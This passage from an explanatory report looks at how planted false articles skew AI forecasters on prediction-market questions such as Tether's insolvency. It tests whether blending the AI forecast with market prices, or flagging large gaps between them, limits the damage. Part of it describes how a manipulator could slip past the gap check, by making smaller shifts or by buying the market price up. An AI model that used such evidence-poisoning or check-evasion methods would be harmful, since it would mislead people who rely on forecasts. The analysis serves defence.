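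None of these experiments used a prediction market in which AI forecasters search for news and only some of them find a planted article. Such a market would be the most direct test of whether AI traders can correct each other's mistakes.

### Blending an AI forecast with a market price

Bridgewater's technical report, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), tested whether combining the AI system's forecasts with market prices improved accuracy. The researchers looked for the weighted average with the best Brier score on two sets of questions, neither of which involved planted false evidence.

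| Questions | AI forecast | Market price | Blend | Weight of the AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 questions from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

On the first set, the market was more accurate than the AI system, but a blend of the two was more accurate than either. On the second set, adding the market price didn't help. The system may already have used the price there, because its score of 0.075 matches its score when the researchers included the price in its instructions. Without the price, it scored 0.085.

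The table shows several ways to combine the AI forecast with the market price on Lu and Zhang's question about whether Tether would become insolvent. It illustrates how much blending could reduce the effect of planted evidence. The log-odds average converts each probability to log-odds, averages them, and converts the result back.

| Method | Forecast before the attack | Forecast after the attack | Squared error after the attack |
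|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecast alone | 15% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Log-odds average | 12% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Plain average | 12% | 52% | 0.27 |
| One-third AI, two-thirds market | 11% | 38% | 0.14 |
| Market price alone | 9% | 9% | 0.01 |

Tether didn't become insolvent, so the plain average roughly halves the error, from 95 to 52 percentage points. But someone who relied on it would still think Tether was more likely than not to fail.

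The log-odds average does worse because it gives more influence to extreme forecasts. If the false articles had raised the AI forecast to 99.9%, its log-odds average with the 9% market price would have been 91%. The plain average could not have been higher than 54.5%, whatever the AI forecast.

When an AI forecast is combined with a market price in a weighted average, manipulation that shifts the AI forecast shifts the combined forecast in proportion to the AI's weight. If that weight is one-third, a 30-point shift in the AI forecast moves the combined forecast by 10 points. If the shift is in a random direction, it raises the combined forecast's Brier score, on average, by only a ninth as much as it raises the AI forecast's. The weight that works best on ordinary questions is still too high when the AI system has read a false article and the traders haven't.

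### A large gap as a warning

The 86-point gap between the attacked Tether forecast and the market price is a useful warning because such a large gap is unusual. The Brier scores for the 1,610 questions imply a typical (root-mean-square) gap of about 21 points between Bridgewater's system and the market. At most about 6% of those questions could have had a gap of 86 points or more, and the real share was probably much smaller.

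Lu and Zhang suggest monitoring AI forecasts against market prices, though they didn't test it. This would also have shown a large gap in two of their other examples, where the market price was 1%. False articles raised the forecast probability that China would unban Bitcoin from 15% to 85%, and the probability that Nice would win the French football league from 25% to 85%.

Large gaps between an AI forecast and the market price can also occur without manipulation. The AI system may have found real news before the traders did, or it may be a poor forecaster. Lu and Zhang's standard forecaster was 34 points too high on average even without an attack, so it would often have been far from the market price.

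A large gap between an AI forecast and the market price is therefore a reason to check the evidence behind the forecast. Automatically replacing the forecast with the price would sometimes make it worse, because the AI system is sometimes right when the market is wrong. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, Bridgewater's system scored better than the market.

A manipulator who knew about the check could aim for a smaller change. Raising the Tether forecast from 15% to 30% would leave an unremarkable gap of 21 points. The check would limit how far someone could move a forecast unnoticed, but it wouldn't prevent smaller distortions.

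### When the market price gives little protection

Many questions have no market price to check an AI forecast against. Only 76 of the 498 questions in one version of ForecastBench came from prediction markets, and a company that wants to know whether a small supplier will fail probably won't find a market for that question.

A manipulator can also plant a story and push the market price at the same time. In a market run by Hanson's market maker with b = 1,000, moving the price from 9% to 60% takes about $822. If the AI forecast is 95%, the plain average of forecast and price is then 77.5%, and the gap between them is only 35 points. Distortions in quiet markets can last for weeks, as they did on Manifold. But the manipulator has money at stake, and would lose $577 on average if the true chance is 9%. Anyone who knows the story is false can try to win that money, so checking AI forecasts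 against a market restores some of the protection that the forecasts lack on their own.

Comparing an AI forecast with the market price is least useful when traders rely on the same forecast. Zhang and Stadie say that systems like the ones they tested are widely deployed on prediction markets. If the fair price for the Tether contract is 9 cents, and traders with half of the market's money adopt the attacked forecast of 95%, the same formula as before gives a price of 52 cents. If those traders have 90% of the money, the price is about 86 cents, which is only about 9 points below the false forecast and would seem to confirm it.

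These figures show what could happen, since it isn't clear how much of the money in prediction markets follows AI forecasts. Users could compare a forecast with the market price from before the suspicious article appeared, which the article couldn't have affected. But that price would miss any genuine news published since.
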